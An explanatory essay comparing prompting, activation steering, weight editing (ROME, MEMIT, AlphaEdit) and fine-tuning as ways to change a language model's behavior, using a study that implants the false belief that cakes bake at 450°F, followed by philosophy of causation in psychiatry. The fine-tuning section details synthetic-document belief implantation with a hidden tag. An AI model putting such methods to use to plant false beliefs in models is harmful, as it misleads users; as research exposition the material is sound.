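# Choosing the causal level at which to change a language model's behavior: prompts, activations and weights

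## What are the four ways to change a language model's behavior?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words "Preheat the oven to", it computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models with further training on conversations. A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers learned in training rather than from written rules, so a developer cannot fix an unwanted behavior by correcting the line of code responsible.

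Four methods are in common use. Prompting changes the text that the model receives. Activation steering changes the numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. Weight editing makes a small calculated change to the numbers set by training, and fine-tuning resumes the training. All four can make the model produce the same sentence, which raises the question of which level is best to intervene at and what one can conclude about the cause when an intervention works. Psychiatrists face a similar question, since a drug, a course of therapy and a change of housing may each relieve the same depression.

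### Tokens, layers, activations and weights

Before a model can work on text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text: the vector at one position receives a contribution from the vectors at earlier positions. A feed-forward network then processes each position by itself. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in, so that at position i and layer l

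hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + fᵢ(l),

where a is the contribution of attention and f that of the feed-forward network. From the last vector at the last position the model computes the probabilities of the next token.

Inside both parts, one operation does most of the work. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write it as

h' = Wh + b.

Here h is the incoming vector and h' is the outgoing vector. W is a matrix, a table of numbers that determine how much each incoming number contributes to each outgoing one, and b is a fixed vector added at the end. (Some models, such as Meta's Llama family, leave b out of most layers, which is the same as setting it to zero.) The entries of W and b are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever the user asks. The vectors h and h' are activations, which the model computes anew for each input and then discards.

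A harmless example helps to distinguish the four methods. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, treat it as true that cakes bake at 450°F (bakers use about 350°F). They compared prompting, editing and fine-tuning. They did not include steering, but it can easily be applied to the same example.

In a version of this layer small enough to work through on paper, the vectors have two entries, with h = (1, 1) when the text is about cake and h = (1, 0) when it is about bread. W passes both through unchanged, and b is zero. The rest of the model produces the answer "350" when this layer outputs (1, 1), and would produce "450" if it output (1, 3). The task is to make the layer output (1, 3) for cake, preferably without changing its output for bread. Real activations have thousands of entries and no such labels,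 but the task is the same in kind.

### Prompting

The simplest way is to tell the model. Put "Professional bakers bake their cakes at 450°F" in front of the question and the answer will usually follow. Attention is the only part of a layer where the vector at one position can affect the vector at another, so the added sentence has to take effect there. In a single unit of attention, called a head, the contribution at position i is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

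aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V hⱼ.

V is another matrix of weights. The shares αᵢⱼ depend on how well the vectors at positions i and j match, and they add up to one. A longer prompt adds terms to the sum, including terms from the tokens "450", and reduces the share of those already there. The changed sum goes into the vector at position i, which changes the input to each later layer. In h' = Wh + b, prompting changes h but not W or b. In the toy layer, the input vector for cake is (1, 3) instead of (1, 1).

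The added text may give examples instead of instructions. When a model learns a task or a fact from its prompt, this is called in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with "in-weights learning", which happens during training. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, however many examples the prompt contains. The paper's experiments used up to 128 question-and-answer examples in the prompt.

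A prompt's wording affects how well it works. Slocum and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 system prompts for each false fact, making each as convincing as it could. (A system prompt is text that whoever runs the model places before the user's conversation.) They kept the prompt that did best on a test in which the model sees a true and a false account side by side and judges which is more likely. This worked better than two other kinds of prompt. One contained 20 finished exchanges, eight repeating the false fact and twelve giving true answers about unrelated things. The other, a plain description of a world where cakes bake at 450°F, did worst.

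### Activation steering

Steering does without the text and changes the activations directly. It needs a direction to push in, and the usual way to find one is a comparison. A researcher runs the model on samples that show the wanted behavior and on samples that show its opposite, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = (1/N) Σ h(xₙ⁺) − (1/M) Σ h(xₘ⁻).

The N positive samples are written x⁺ and the M negative ones x⁻. The result v is the steering vector, and the method goes by the name of difference in means. While the model generates its answer, the researcher adds v to the output of the layer with a chosen strength m:

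h' = Wh + b + mv.

An early version, Activation Addition, computed its vector from the difference between just two prompts, so the vector also captured incidental differences such as length or punctuation. Panickssery and colleagues' *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced the form now in general use, which averages over hundreds of varied pairs so that these incidental differences mostly cancel out. This form also adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas Activation Addition added it at one position near the start of the text.

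For the cake example, a pair can be the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, a format described in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The positive sample is "At what temperature do cakes bake? (A) 350°F (B) 450°F" followed by B, and the negative sample is the same question followed by A. The two options should be swapped in half of the pairs, because otherwise the vector will partly represent the letter B. The number of samples can be modest; *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 positive and 50 negative ones.

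One can also get a direction by training a linear classifier to tell the positive activations from the negative ones and using its weights as v. Another option is the first principal component of the differences between pairs, which is the direction along which they vary most. A method aimed at truthfulness trains a classifier for each attention head and shifts only the heads that predict best. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews most of these methods and chooses the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported.

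The remaining choices are the layer and the strength, m. There is no formula for choosing the layer, so researchers try several and tend to end up somewhere in the middle of the stack. Xu and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 14, about halfway up in both. The usual reasoning is that the early layers are still processing the form of the words, and the last ones have nearly determined the next token. A positive m pushes the model toward 450°F and a negative m toward 350°F. In the same experiments, the log-odds of the wanted answer rose roughly in a straight line while m was small, then flattened out. The model's ability to write coherent text on the subject was best near m = 0 and declined in both directions, so in practice m has an upper limit, which researchers find by trial.

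In the toy layer, v = (0, 1) and m = 2 give the desired output for cake, (1, 3). The output for bread also changes, from (1, 0) to (1, 2), because the method adds the same mv to whatever the layer computes. This is convenient for a broad trait such as politeness but rather imprecise for a single fact about ovens, which may be why research on implanting facts has mostly used other methods.

### Weight editing

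An edit to W can be more selective, because the effect of W depends on its input. The aim is a small change ΔW that gives a new output for cake and the old output for everything else. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrote single facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Researchers call this family of methods "locate-then-edit", after its two stages.

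To locate a fact, Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing. They ran the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle". The first run was normal, and they saved all its activations. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. The third run kept the noise but restored one saved activation, at one layer and one position, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only a feed-forward network's contribution at that position recovered 6.6 points at the best layer, compared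 with 1.6 for attention. They inferred that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once its name is complete. In the cake example, the corresponding position would be the last token of a phrase like "cake baking".

A feed-forward network consists of two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. A key k is an input vector that represents a subject, and a value v* is the output vector that holds what the model has stored about that subject. Training makes WK roughly equal to V, where the columns of K are all the stored keys and the columns of V are their values. Changing a fact means finding the key for its subject, computing a new value, and altering W so that the key retrieves the new value.

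The key is simply an average of the vectors that enter the matrix at the subject's last token when the model reads the subject after 50 different random openings. Finding the new value takes a search. Starting from the old output, gradient descent (a procedure that improves a set of numbers by many small steps) adjusts the vector until the model completes the sentence with the new answer. A second term in the search penalizes any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the landmark's city without changing what kind of thing the model takes it to be. No weights have changed yet.

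Inserting the pair is then a matter of algebra. ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that keeps ŴK as close to V as possible while meeting the condition Ŵk = v* exactly. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The change is a rank-one matrix, a column times a row of numbers. It moves every input it affects in the same direction, Λ, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches the key. C equals KKᵀ and records which directions are common among the stored keys. Nobody has the full list of keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by the inverse of C turns the change away from directions that are common in ordinary text.

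The toy layer shows why C is needed. Without C, the formula gives a change that adds the sum of both inputs to the second output. Cake goes to (1, 3), as intended, but bread also changes, from (1, 0) to (1, 1), because its key overlaps with cake's. C reduces this spillover but does not eliminate it.

ROME handles one fact at a time, and its edits get in each other's way when they pile up. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore extended it to thousands of facts at once under the name MEMIT. They stack all the new keys in a matrix K₁ and all the new values in V₁, write R = V₁ − WK₁ for what the old weights get wrong, and solve for a single change:

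ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ plays the part that C played in ROME, with an adjustable factor that sets how much weight old knowledge gets relative to new. The method also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-weight model GPT-J), so that no single matrix has to change much. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J produced 96.7% of the new facts correctly, and 89.7% when the question was paraphrased. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, it produced 21.0% of the new facts correctly.

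MEMIT weighs old facts against new ones, and a trade-off of this kind can always go against the old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace it with a restriction on where the change may go. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the knowledge to protect, K₀, and look for the directions in which none of these keys points. Those directions make up the null space. A matrix P projects onto it, meaning that P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the null space and deletes the rest. Since PK₀ = 0, any change of the form ΔP satisfies

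(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

and the layer returns exactly what it returned before for every protected key. With protection taken care of, the fit can concentrate on the new facts. The result looks much like MEMIT's, with P inserted and C₀ gone:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

Kₚ holds the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds, which the edit should also preserve, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small. In the toy layer, protecting bread means the change can use only the second input, which is zero for bread. Ignoring the I term, the edit now triples that input's effect on the second output. Cake's output becomes (1, 3), and bread's stays at (1, 0).

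In theory, this works perfectly. In a real model, the 100,000 keys point at least a little in nearly every direction, so a strict null space hardly exists. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as empty when its eigenvalue (a measure of how much the keys use it) is below 0.01. The proof also covers only the sampled keys, at the edited layer. Even so, the method works well by the standards of the field. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of the edits succeeded, against 65.7% with MEMIT, though on GPT-J the two methods scored within about a point of each other. The score for preserving answers about closely related, unedited subjects fell from 89.5 to 67.9.

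Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same figures on the original models but less consistent results on newer model families. When they made more edits, performance held up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. They point out that the null space has a limited number of dimensions and that AlphaEdit computes it once, at the start. MEMIT's C₀ term is meant to protect existing knowledge but doesn't guarantee that it will, whereas they say MEMIT has no such term.

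To change a fact about baking a cake, AlphaEdit takes a sentence in a fixed format, with a subject, an old object and a new one: "The optimal temperature for cake baking is", 350°F, 450°F. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant a longer false description, in which bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. They split the description into single claims, had a model rewrite each claim in AlphaEdit's format, and inserted them all together. The rewriting was the hard part, because the key is the vector at the last token of the subject, which carries information about the whole sentence so far. A wordy sentence therefore gives a muddled key, while a terse one leaves out what the claim is about.

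### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes weights without first asking where a fact sits. One collects texts and lets the model predict each token from the tokens before it. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. Calculus gives the gradient, which says for each weight how L would change if that weight went up slightly. Then every weight takes a small step the other way:

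W ← W − η ∂L/∂W,

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Thousands of such steps, each on a small batch of text, make up a training run.

Fine-tuning the toy layer on cake alone by gradient descent, with (1, 3) as the target and squared error as the loss, produces the same change as the rank-one edit without C, including the spillover onto bread. Adding bread to the training data, with its old output as the target, leads to the AlphaEdit solution instead. In fine-tuning, the choice of training data protects existing outputs, as C or P does in editing.

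Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual economy. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

h' = (W + BA)h + b.

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With a rank of 64, A has 64 rows and B has 64 columns, so together they contain about one million weights, and gradient descent changes only these. The resulting change can move outputs in at most 64 independent directions, which is plenty for one fact. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64, but found that rank one could also implant a false fact if they went through the training documents ten times instead of once.

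Choosing the training data is harder. Training on a single sentence repeated many times mainly teaches the model to repeat the sentence. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead spreads the claim across texts that have other purposes, which is how facts appear in a model's original training data. Slocum and colleagues adapted the method from work that Rowan Wang and others published on an Anthropic research blog in April 2025. It starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposes types of document that could exist in that world, such as a textbook chapter, a news article or an academic paper. For each type, it proposes specific documents, writes them in full, and then critiques and revises them. In the cake example, the result is a small collection of documents that treat 450°F as common knowledge.

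For their main runs they made 40,000 documents per fact, of about 500 tokens each. These 20 million tokens cost about $80 with one of Anthropic's small models or $16 with one of OpenAI's. The effect on answers typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. When they varied the documents, those that stated the claim directly and agreed with one another worked markedly better than vague or inconsistent ones. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the documents to famous experts and institutions made no clear difference.

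A model trained only on such documents brings up the implanted fact when nobody asked for it. To counter this, Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and excluded the tag from the loss, so that the model learns the content but associates bringing it up with the tag, which users never type. With both measures, one pass of LoRA training on the mixture produces a model that recommends 450°F with nothing about cakes in its prompt. Trained, prompted and edited models differ a good deal in how firmly they hold to such a claim under questioning.

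### Three meanings of "level"

It is natural to say that these methods act at different levels, and the word then covers at least three things.

One meaning of "level" is location, or where a method intervenes in the computation. Prompting changes the input, steering changes the activations at some layer, and editing and fine-tuning change the weights. A diagram of the model is nearly enough to identify a method's level in this sense.

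Another is grain, or how coarsely one describes the cause. For a prompt, "somebody told the model that cakes bake at 450°F" is a coarse description, and "the seventeenth token is 450 and not 350" is a fine one. One can also describe a weight change finely, by listing the million numbers in a LoRA update, or coarsely, by saying that the model trained on documents that agree on 450°F. Changing weights doesn't require choosing them individually. A person who runs synthetic document fine-tuning chooses a claim, and gradient descent determines the weights. ROME, by contrast, calculates the change entry by entry.

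The remaining meaning is timing, whether the change happens before the model goes into use or while it runs. Changes to weights often happen in training and changes to activations often happen in use, but they don't have to. Anyone can add mv to b once, save the file and distribute a model that is always steered, with no training involved. Changes made by training can also be applied at the moment of use. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies keep one base model and attach different LoRA updates for different clients. ROME is also hard to classify, because it changes weights before use and trains on no documents, yet it uses gradient descent to find the new value.

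Somebody who claims that a behavior "comes from the weights" may mean that the behavior persists across prompts, that training produced it, or that only a description in terms of individual weights would explain it. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false, so it helps to ask which one they mean. The methods also overlap, and Xu and colleagues write steering, LoRA and direct weight changes as variants of one formula.

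The choice of method often depends on access. A customer of a commercial chatbot can usually only prompt it, though some providers also offer fine-tuning on their own terms. When Slocum and colleagues moved from Llama to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered no training on plain documents, so they had to write their false facts into sample conversations. Reversing a prompt takes care, because the answers the model gave under a deleted instruction still act as a prompt while they remain in the conversation. Edits can also be lost unintentionally, because later fine-tuning often wears them away, as Cheng and colleagues found.

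| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text, and through attention the activations h; W and b stay the same | The input box, or the system prompt | Delete the text and the answers given under it |
| Activation steering | The output of a chosen layer, by adding mv | Reading and writing activations while the model runs | Stop adding the vector |
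| Weight editing (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | Selected feed-forward matrices, by a calculated ΔW | Weights and activations, plus sample text to estimate what to protect | Subtract ΔW, or restore a saved copy |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | A trained addition BA; W itself stays frozen | Weights and training hardware, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Detach BA; if someone has merged it into W, subtract it |
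| Fine-tuning of all weights | Potentially every W and b | The same, with far more memory | Restore a saved copy |

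## How does psychiatry decide what counts as a cause?

Psychiatrists cite very different kinds of causes for the same illness. For depression, they cite genes, low levels of serotonin (a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells), a belief that one is worthless, the death of a parent, and poverty. Different researchers study each of these with their own methods, and the results are hard to compare. A twin study estimates how much of the variation in a population is associated with genetic differences, a drug trial reports a drop in a symptom score, and a survey finds that poor people are ill more often.

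Kenneth Kendler, a psychiatrist who works on genetics, and John Campbell, a philosopher, called this a "confusing plethora of causal claims" in *Interventionist causal models in psychiatry* (2008) and proposed one test for all of them. They wanted to move psychiatry past the long debate over mind and brain, which they thought had yielded little of practical use, without adopting a vague holism in which everything is relevant to mental illness. The test therefore had to allow causes of any kind while still ruling out some candidates.

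Such a test would help doctors choose treatments. Kästner's *Identifying Causes in Psychiatry* gives the example of memory loss after a car crash. The cause might be post-traumatic stress or gas the patient breathed in during the accident, and the right treatment depends on which it was.

### Woodward's definition of a cause

Kendler and Campbell took their test from the philosopher James Woodward, who set out interventionism at length in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. C and E are variables, such as a dose, an income, or whether a person holds a certain belief. Debt and depression, for example, often occur together. If debt causes depression, paying off people's debts should make some of them less depressed. But paying off the debts won't change the depression if heavy drinking causes both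 and debt has no effect of its own on depression.

Under the full definition, C is a direct cause of E, relative to a chosen set of variables, if intervening on C changes E while every other variable in the set is held fixed. C is a contributing cause if a chain of direct causes leads from C to E, and intervening on C changes E while the variables off that chain are held fixed. For example, poverty might contribute to depression through bad housing and poor sleep.

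Much then depends on what counts as an intervention, since there are many clumsy ways to change C. Woodward sets four conditions that I must meet to be an intervention on C with respect to E:

- I causes C.
- I overrides all other causes of C, so that the value of C depends on I alone.
- Any causal route from I to E goes through C.
- I is statistically independent of every cause of E that acts by a route outside C.

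The intervention doesn't have to be something people could carry out (Gebharter and Sekatskaya, 2024, *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*). An accident or a death can qualify. The definition is circular, since its conditions include the word "cause", so Woodward's theory doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler. It describes how to get from some causal knowledge (this therapy changes this belief) to more of it (the belief affects the illness).

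### Grief and depression: a worked example

Kästner describes an imaginary patient, Tom, who is mentally healthy until his father dies. Tom's grief is so severe and prolonged that it develops into depression, although nothing else in his life has changed. Here, C is the grief, E is the depression and I is the father's death.

The death causes the grief, and it overrides the grief's other causes well enough if Tom would have grieved about as much whatever else was going on. But the death may also lead to depression by routes other than grief. If the father had been helping with the rent, his death would also bring money trouble, which can make a person depressed without any grief. Kästner excludes this by stipulating that nothing else changed, which a clinician cannot do. The death may also not be independent of the other causes of Tom's illness. If the father was depressed himself and drank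 himself to death, Tom may have inherited a risk of depression that also helped to cause the death.

A clinical trial can come closer to the ideal. Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with severe grief and toss a coin to decide whether each one receives a therapy directed at grief. The coin toss is independent of the patients' genes, incomes and families. The therapy only reduces grief somewhat, so it doesn't override the other causes of grief, but Gebharter and Sekatskaya leave that condition out of their version on the grounds that the theory works without it. A more serious problem is that spending an hour a week with an attentive listener may improve a patient's mood without affecting the grief. A good trial therefore gives the comparison group the same hours of company without the grief therapy. If depression then falls further in the therapy group, and no other difference between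 the groups explains it, grief is a cause of depression by Woodward's definition.

Campbell himself came to think that the overriding condition fits psychology badly, and Kaiserman (2018) takes up his objection in *Interventionism and mental surgery*. People usually hold beliefs for reasons, and those reasons are among the beliefs' causes. An intervention that overrode them all would make a person believe something regardless of the evidence, which is closer to hypnosis than to therapy. A therapist who argues with a patient adds a reason and leaves the others in place.

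### How a belief can be a cause

None of the conditions concerns what C is made of. To find out whether a belief in one's own worthlessness causes depression, researchers need to change the belief, measure depression and make a fair comparison. One way to change the belief is cognitive behavioral therapy, in which patients learn to examine and revise such thoughts. The researchers don't need to know whether the belief is identical to a brain state, depends on one, or is something else.

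Kendler and Campbell consider this neutrality one of the account's main attractions. They also separate the question of whether C causes E from how it does so. Medicine already does this with drugs. Kästner notes that a trial can establish that an antidepressant helps without showing whether it removes the cause of the illness or interferes with the brain processes that make up the illness. Once researchers know that changing a belief changes a patient's mood, they know where a mechanism must begin and end, which makes it easier to look for.

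Proposed biological causes have to pass the same test. Finding that a gene variant is more common among depressed people isn't enough, since ancestry or family circumstances might explain the association. The test also isn't a good measure of how useful it is to know about a cause, so philosophers compare the causes that pass it by further standards such as stability, proportionality and specificity.

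### Changing oneself

In *Top-down causation in psychiatric disorders*, Kendler and Woodward (2021) consider people who intervene on themselves, rather than having someone else intervene as in a trial. They start with four clinical vignettes in which a high-level psychological process, such as a religious belief or a deep commitment to another person, appears to have altered the risk or course of a disorder. Causation in these cases seems to run downward, from a person's convictions to the biology of the illness, an idea Kendler and Woodward say neuroscientists in particular tend to distrust.

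Kendler and Woodward's explanation relies on what they call a control variable, which they compare to a radio's tuning dial. A listener turns the dial to get a station, usually without knowing how the radio works. People cannot directly adjust the brain systems that put them at risk, but a man who drinks too much can make a solemn promise to his daughter, which then affects his drinking through physical processes he knows nothing about. He can also stop seeing the friends he drinks with. They include such choices of environment because moving into safer surroundings changes a person's own risk.

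A person can intervene on himself only if the part of him that intervenes is partly separate from the part that changes. Kendler and Woodward therefore conclude that the self must contain mental capacities that are at least partly independent. If the man's resolve simply rose and fell with his craving, it would be another symptom of the craving and could not control it.

It is hard to tell how independent a person's resolve is from other causes of recovery. People who resolve to stop drinking may be those whose craving has already begun to fade, or who have more help at home. Their resolve would then be correlated with these other causes, and Woodward's independence condition would fail. Vignettes cannot settle this, because they include no comparison with similar people who made no such resolution. They do make it plausible that self-intervention happens, and they show what conditions it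 would have to meet to count as causation.

### What "top-down" means

In Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels*, a higher-level variable causes a lower-level one when intervening on the first regularly changes the second. Countless arrangements of molecules can give a gas the same temperature. To meet the regularity condition, temperature must have the same effect under all or nearly all of these arrangements.

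Total cholesterol is the usual example of a variable with no single effect. In the simple version that philosophers use, low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol prevents it, so the same increase in the total can do harm or good, depending on which kind has risen. Some psychiatric variables may have the same problem. If "low mood" covers several brain states with different consequences, the question of what low mood causes has no single answer.

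Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, accept that high-level causes exist but deny that a mechanism and its own components ever cause changes in each other. They argue that a cause must be distinct from its effect, and a whole is not distinct from its parts. Causation also normally runs one way, as when a virus produces spots on the skin but the spots don't produce the infection. But a change in a mechanism is also a change in its parts, and vice versa. In the eye, for example, light alters a molecule in the retina called rhodopsin, which helps cause an electrical signal in the cell. The alteration of rhodopsin is part of the eye's conversion of light into nerve signals, so it makes no sense to call it a cause of that conversion. Craver and Bechtel analyze what people call top-down causation as causation within one level combined with composition between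 levels. On this analysis, the promise causes the man to walk past the bar, and walking past the bar partly consists of events in his brain.

Woodward agrees that wholes don't cause their parts, because he thinks only variables can be causes, and wholes and parts are things. But a variable of the whole can affect a variable of a part. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects the ion channels, tiny gates that are part of the membrane. The dispute makes little practical difference to a psychiatrist, because both sides can accept that a promise affects what a man later does. They differ over how to describe the promise's relation to his brain.

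### The exclusion argument

Another objection is that promises, beliefs and grief cause nothing at all. Its best-known version comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Suppose that Tom's grief is not identical to any state of his brain, but cannot change unless his brain changes too. Philosophers say that such grief supervenes on the brain. Suppose also that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Then when Tom fails to get out of bed, some state of his brain is enough to explain why his muscles don't move. Either his behavior always has two sufficient causes, one mental and one physical, or his grief contributes nothing. Kim thought such constant double causation absurd, so he concluded that mental states distinct from physical ones cause nothing.

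Kim regarded the idea of causation behind this argument as perfectly intuitive. In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo report three experiments that tested this claim. Laypeople were willing to call both a high-level property and its realizer causes of the same effect, and the double causation didn't trouble them. Their answers don't refute Kim, but he can no longer appeal to common sense for support.

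List and Menzies, in *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, dispute the principle that a sufficient low-level cause always excludes a high-level one. They argue that if a cause is something that makes a difference, the principle holds only in some cases. In a stock example, a pigeon that pecks at anything red sees a scarlet card and pecks. The card being scarlet was sufficient, but a crimson card would have worked as well, so it seems more accurate to say that the pigeon pecked because the card was red. In a case like this, the high-level cause can even exclude the low-level one.

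Baumgartner argues in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* that Woodward's original definition rules out the simpler solution interventionism seemed to offer, which was to change the mental state and see what happens. The argument has four steps, in which M is Tom's grief, P is the brain state that realizes it, and E is his staying in bed.

1. M cannot change unless P changes, so anything that changes M also changes P.
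2. P causes E. The route from P to E doesn't go through M, because P realizes M and realizing is not causing.
3. Anything that changes M therefore also changes a cause of E that lies outside M, which violates the condition of independence.
4. Hence no intervention on M with respect to E is possible, and by Woodward's definition M doesn't cause E.

Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it affects its outcome by more than one route. Fazzini (2025), in *Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism*, uses this term to explain the objection that every intervention on the mind is also an intervention on the brain, so it never isolates the mental variable. Researchers can correct ordinary fat-handedness with better study design. For example, when a therapist's attention lifts the patient's mood, they can give the comparison group equal attention. They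 can't control for brain states in the same way, because no comparison group could have the same brain states but different grief.

Leaving P out of the model doesn't help either. Woodward defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables, but his independence condition covers every cause of E, whether or not it is in the set. Otherwise, researchers could get rid of a confounding factor by not recording it. For example, if a study of debt and depression doesn't record drinking, drinking can still confound the results.

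### Woodward's amendment and its critics

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that the argument is mistaken about what to hold fixed. Researchers hold other causes fixed so that they don't confuse the effects of those causes with the effect of C. He argues that the realizer of C creates no such confusion. Researchers don't study the effect of total cholesterol by changing the total while keeping both kinds of cholesterol constant, and they don't conclude that a pill is useless because they can't give it to patients while holding its chemistry fixed.

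He therefore exempts realizers in both parts of the definition. An intervention on C may change the realizer of C, and may affect E through that realizer, but it must still be independent of all other causes of E. C is a direct cause of E if such an intervention changes E while every other variable in the set, except the realizers of C and E, stays fixed. Under the amended definition, grief can again be a cause of Tom's staying in bed, and a trial of grief therapy can test whether it is.

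Baumgartner thinks that the examples don't support the exemption. Total cholesterol is just the sum of the two kinds, and a pill works through its chemistry. Each case has only one set of causal powers under two descriptions, so two causes cannot be confused. But non-reductive physicalists, the philosophers whom Woodward's amendment would help, say that grief is something more than the brain state that realizes it, and some say that it has causal powers of its own. If it does, the brain state is a second cause that might be responsible for the whole effect, and ignoring it requires an argument.

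His other criticism is that Woodward's amended definition always favors the account in which grief is a cause, and that this preference cannot come from data. On that account, Tom's grief and his brain state both help to keep him in bed. On the rival account, called epiphenomenalism, only the brain state does, and the grief merely accompanies it. The only experiment that could tell the two accounts apart would change the grief while holding the brain state fixed, and supervenience makes that impossible. They therefore predict the same result for every experiment that anyone could perform. In *The Inherent Empirical Underdetermination of Mental Causation* (2018), Baumgartner concludes that for a non-reductive physicalist, crediting the mind with causal power is a modeling choice.

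According to Baumgartner, Woodward argues that there is no real choice to make between these accounts. If no possible manipulation distinguishes them, they describe the same causal structure. This is consistent with the rest of Woodward's theory, but it will not satisfy anyone who wanted an experiment to prove that the mind has causal powers of its own.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya have since given a version of the exclusion argument that needs fewer assumptions. They follow Woodward's recommendation that a causal model contain only variables that one can set independently, which keeps grief and the brain state that realizes it out of the same model. If grief causes E in a model that leaves out the brain state, then the brain state causes E in a model where it replaces grief, because whatever changed the grief also changed the brain state. By a similar replacement, the therapy that acts on grief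 causes the brain state. The therapy therefore affects E by two routes, and so was never an intervention on grief in the original sense. The argument doesn't assume that physical events always have sufficient physical causes, so it is also a problem for dualists who think that the mind supervenes on the brain. It applies to mental effects as well as physical ones, which implies that Tom's grief could not cause even his depression.

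Gebharter and Sekatskaya avoid the problem by loosening supervenience. In their illustration, a brain variable has four possible states, in which a certain mental state has probability 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. In the first three, the person might or might not be in that mental state, so an intervention could in principle change the mental state without changing the brain state. But then two people with exactly the same brain state could differ in whether they were grieving. And if that difference affected someone's movements, those movements would no longer have a sufficient physical cause. Gebharter and Sekatskaya acknowledge this conflict and suggest either giving up the principle that physical causes suffice or limiting mental causes to mental effects. They also point out that nobody inferred strict supervenience from data.

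The exclusion argument changes very little for a psychiatrist choosing a treatment. The same patients recover in the same trials whether the cause is grief or the brain state that realizes it. The argument also doesn't favor drugs over therapy, because it applies equally well to a serotonin level and the arrangement of molecules that realizes it. Most people would answer that the serotonin level is nothing over and above the molecules, so the two don't compete as causes. Anyone willing to say the same of grief and the brain state can keep grief as a cause. The argument is a problem mainly for those who want the mind to be distinct from the brain and to have causal powers of its own.

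Woodward's exemption covers only realizers, and researchers often don't know which variables those are. Low serotonin might cause depression, or it might be part of what depression is. Kästner proposes that psychiatrists first use interventions to find out what makes a difference to what, and only then sort causes from realizers by other means. One of her methods is to intervene in both directions. Fear raises a person's heart rate, and a treadmill raises it without causing fear. If many attempts (she suggests 1,000) to produce fear by raising the heart rate all fail, fear is probably a cause of the faster heartbeat. If some succeed, she finds it more plausible that the heartbeat realizes the fear. This second inference seems weak for psychiatry, because a racing heart can cause panic, which then speeds up the heart. Kästner also uses timing as a clue, which helps here because causes come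 before their effects.

Prompting a language model raises the same difficulty. The sentence "Professional bakers bake their cakes at 450°F" can lead a model to treat 450°F as the right temperature. That state consists of activations, so no prompt can change it without changing some of them. The prompt is an ordinary cause, because it comes first and the activations follow from it. But the resulting state can be described either as "the model treats 450°F as correct" or as a long list of numbers, and an experiment that changes only the prompt cannot show which description identifies the cause of the model's answer.

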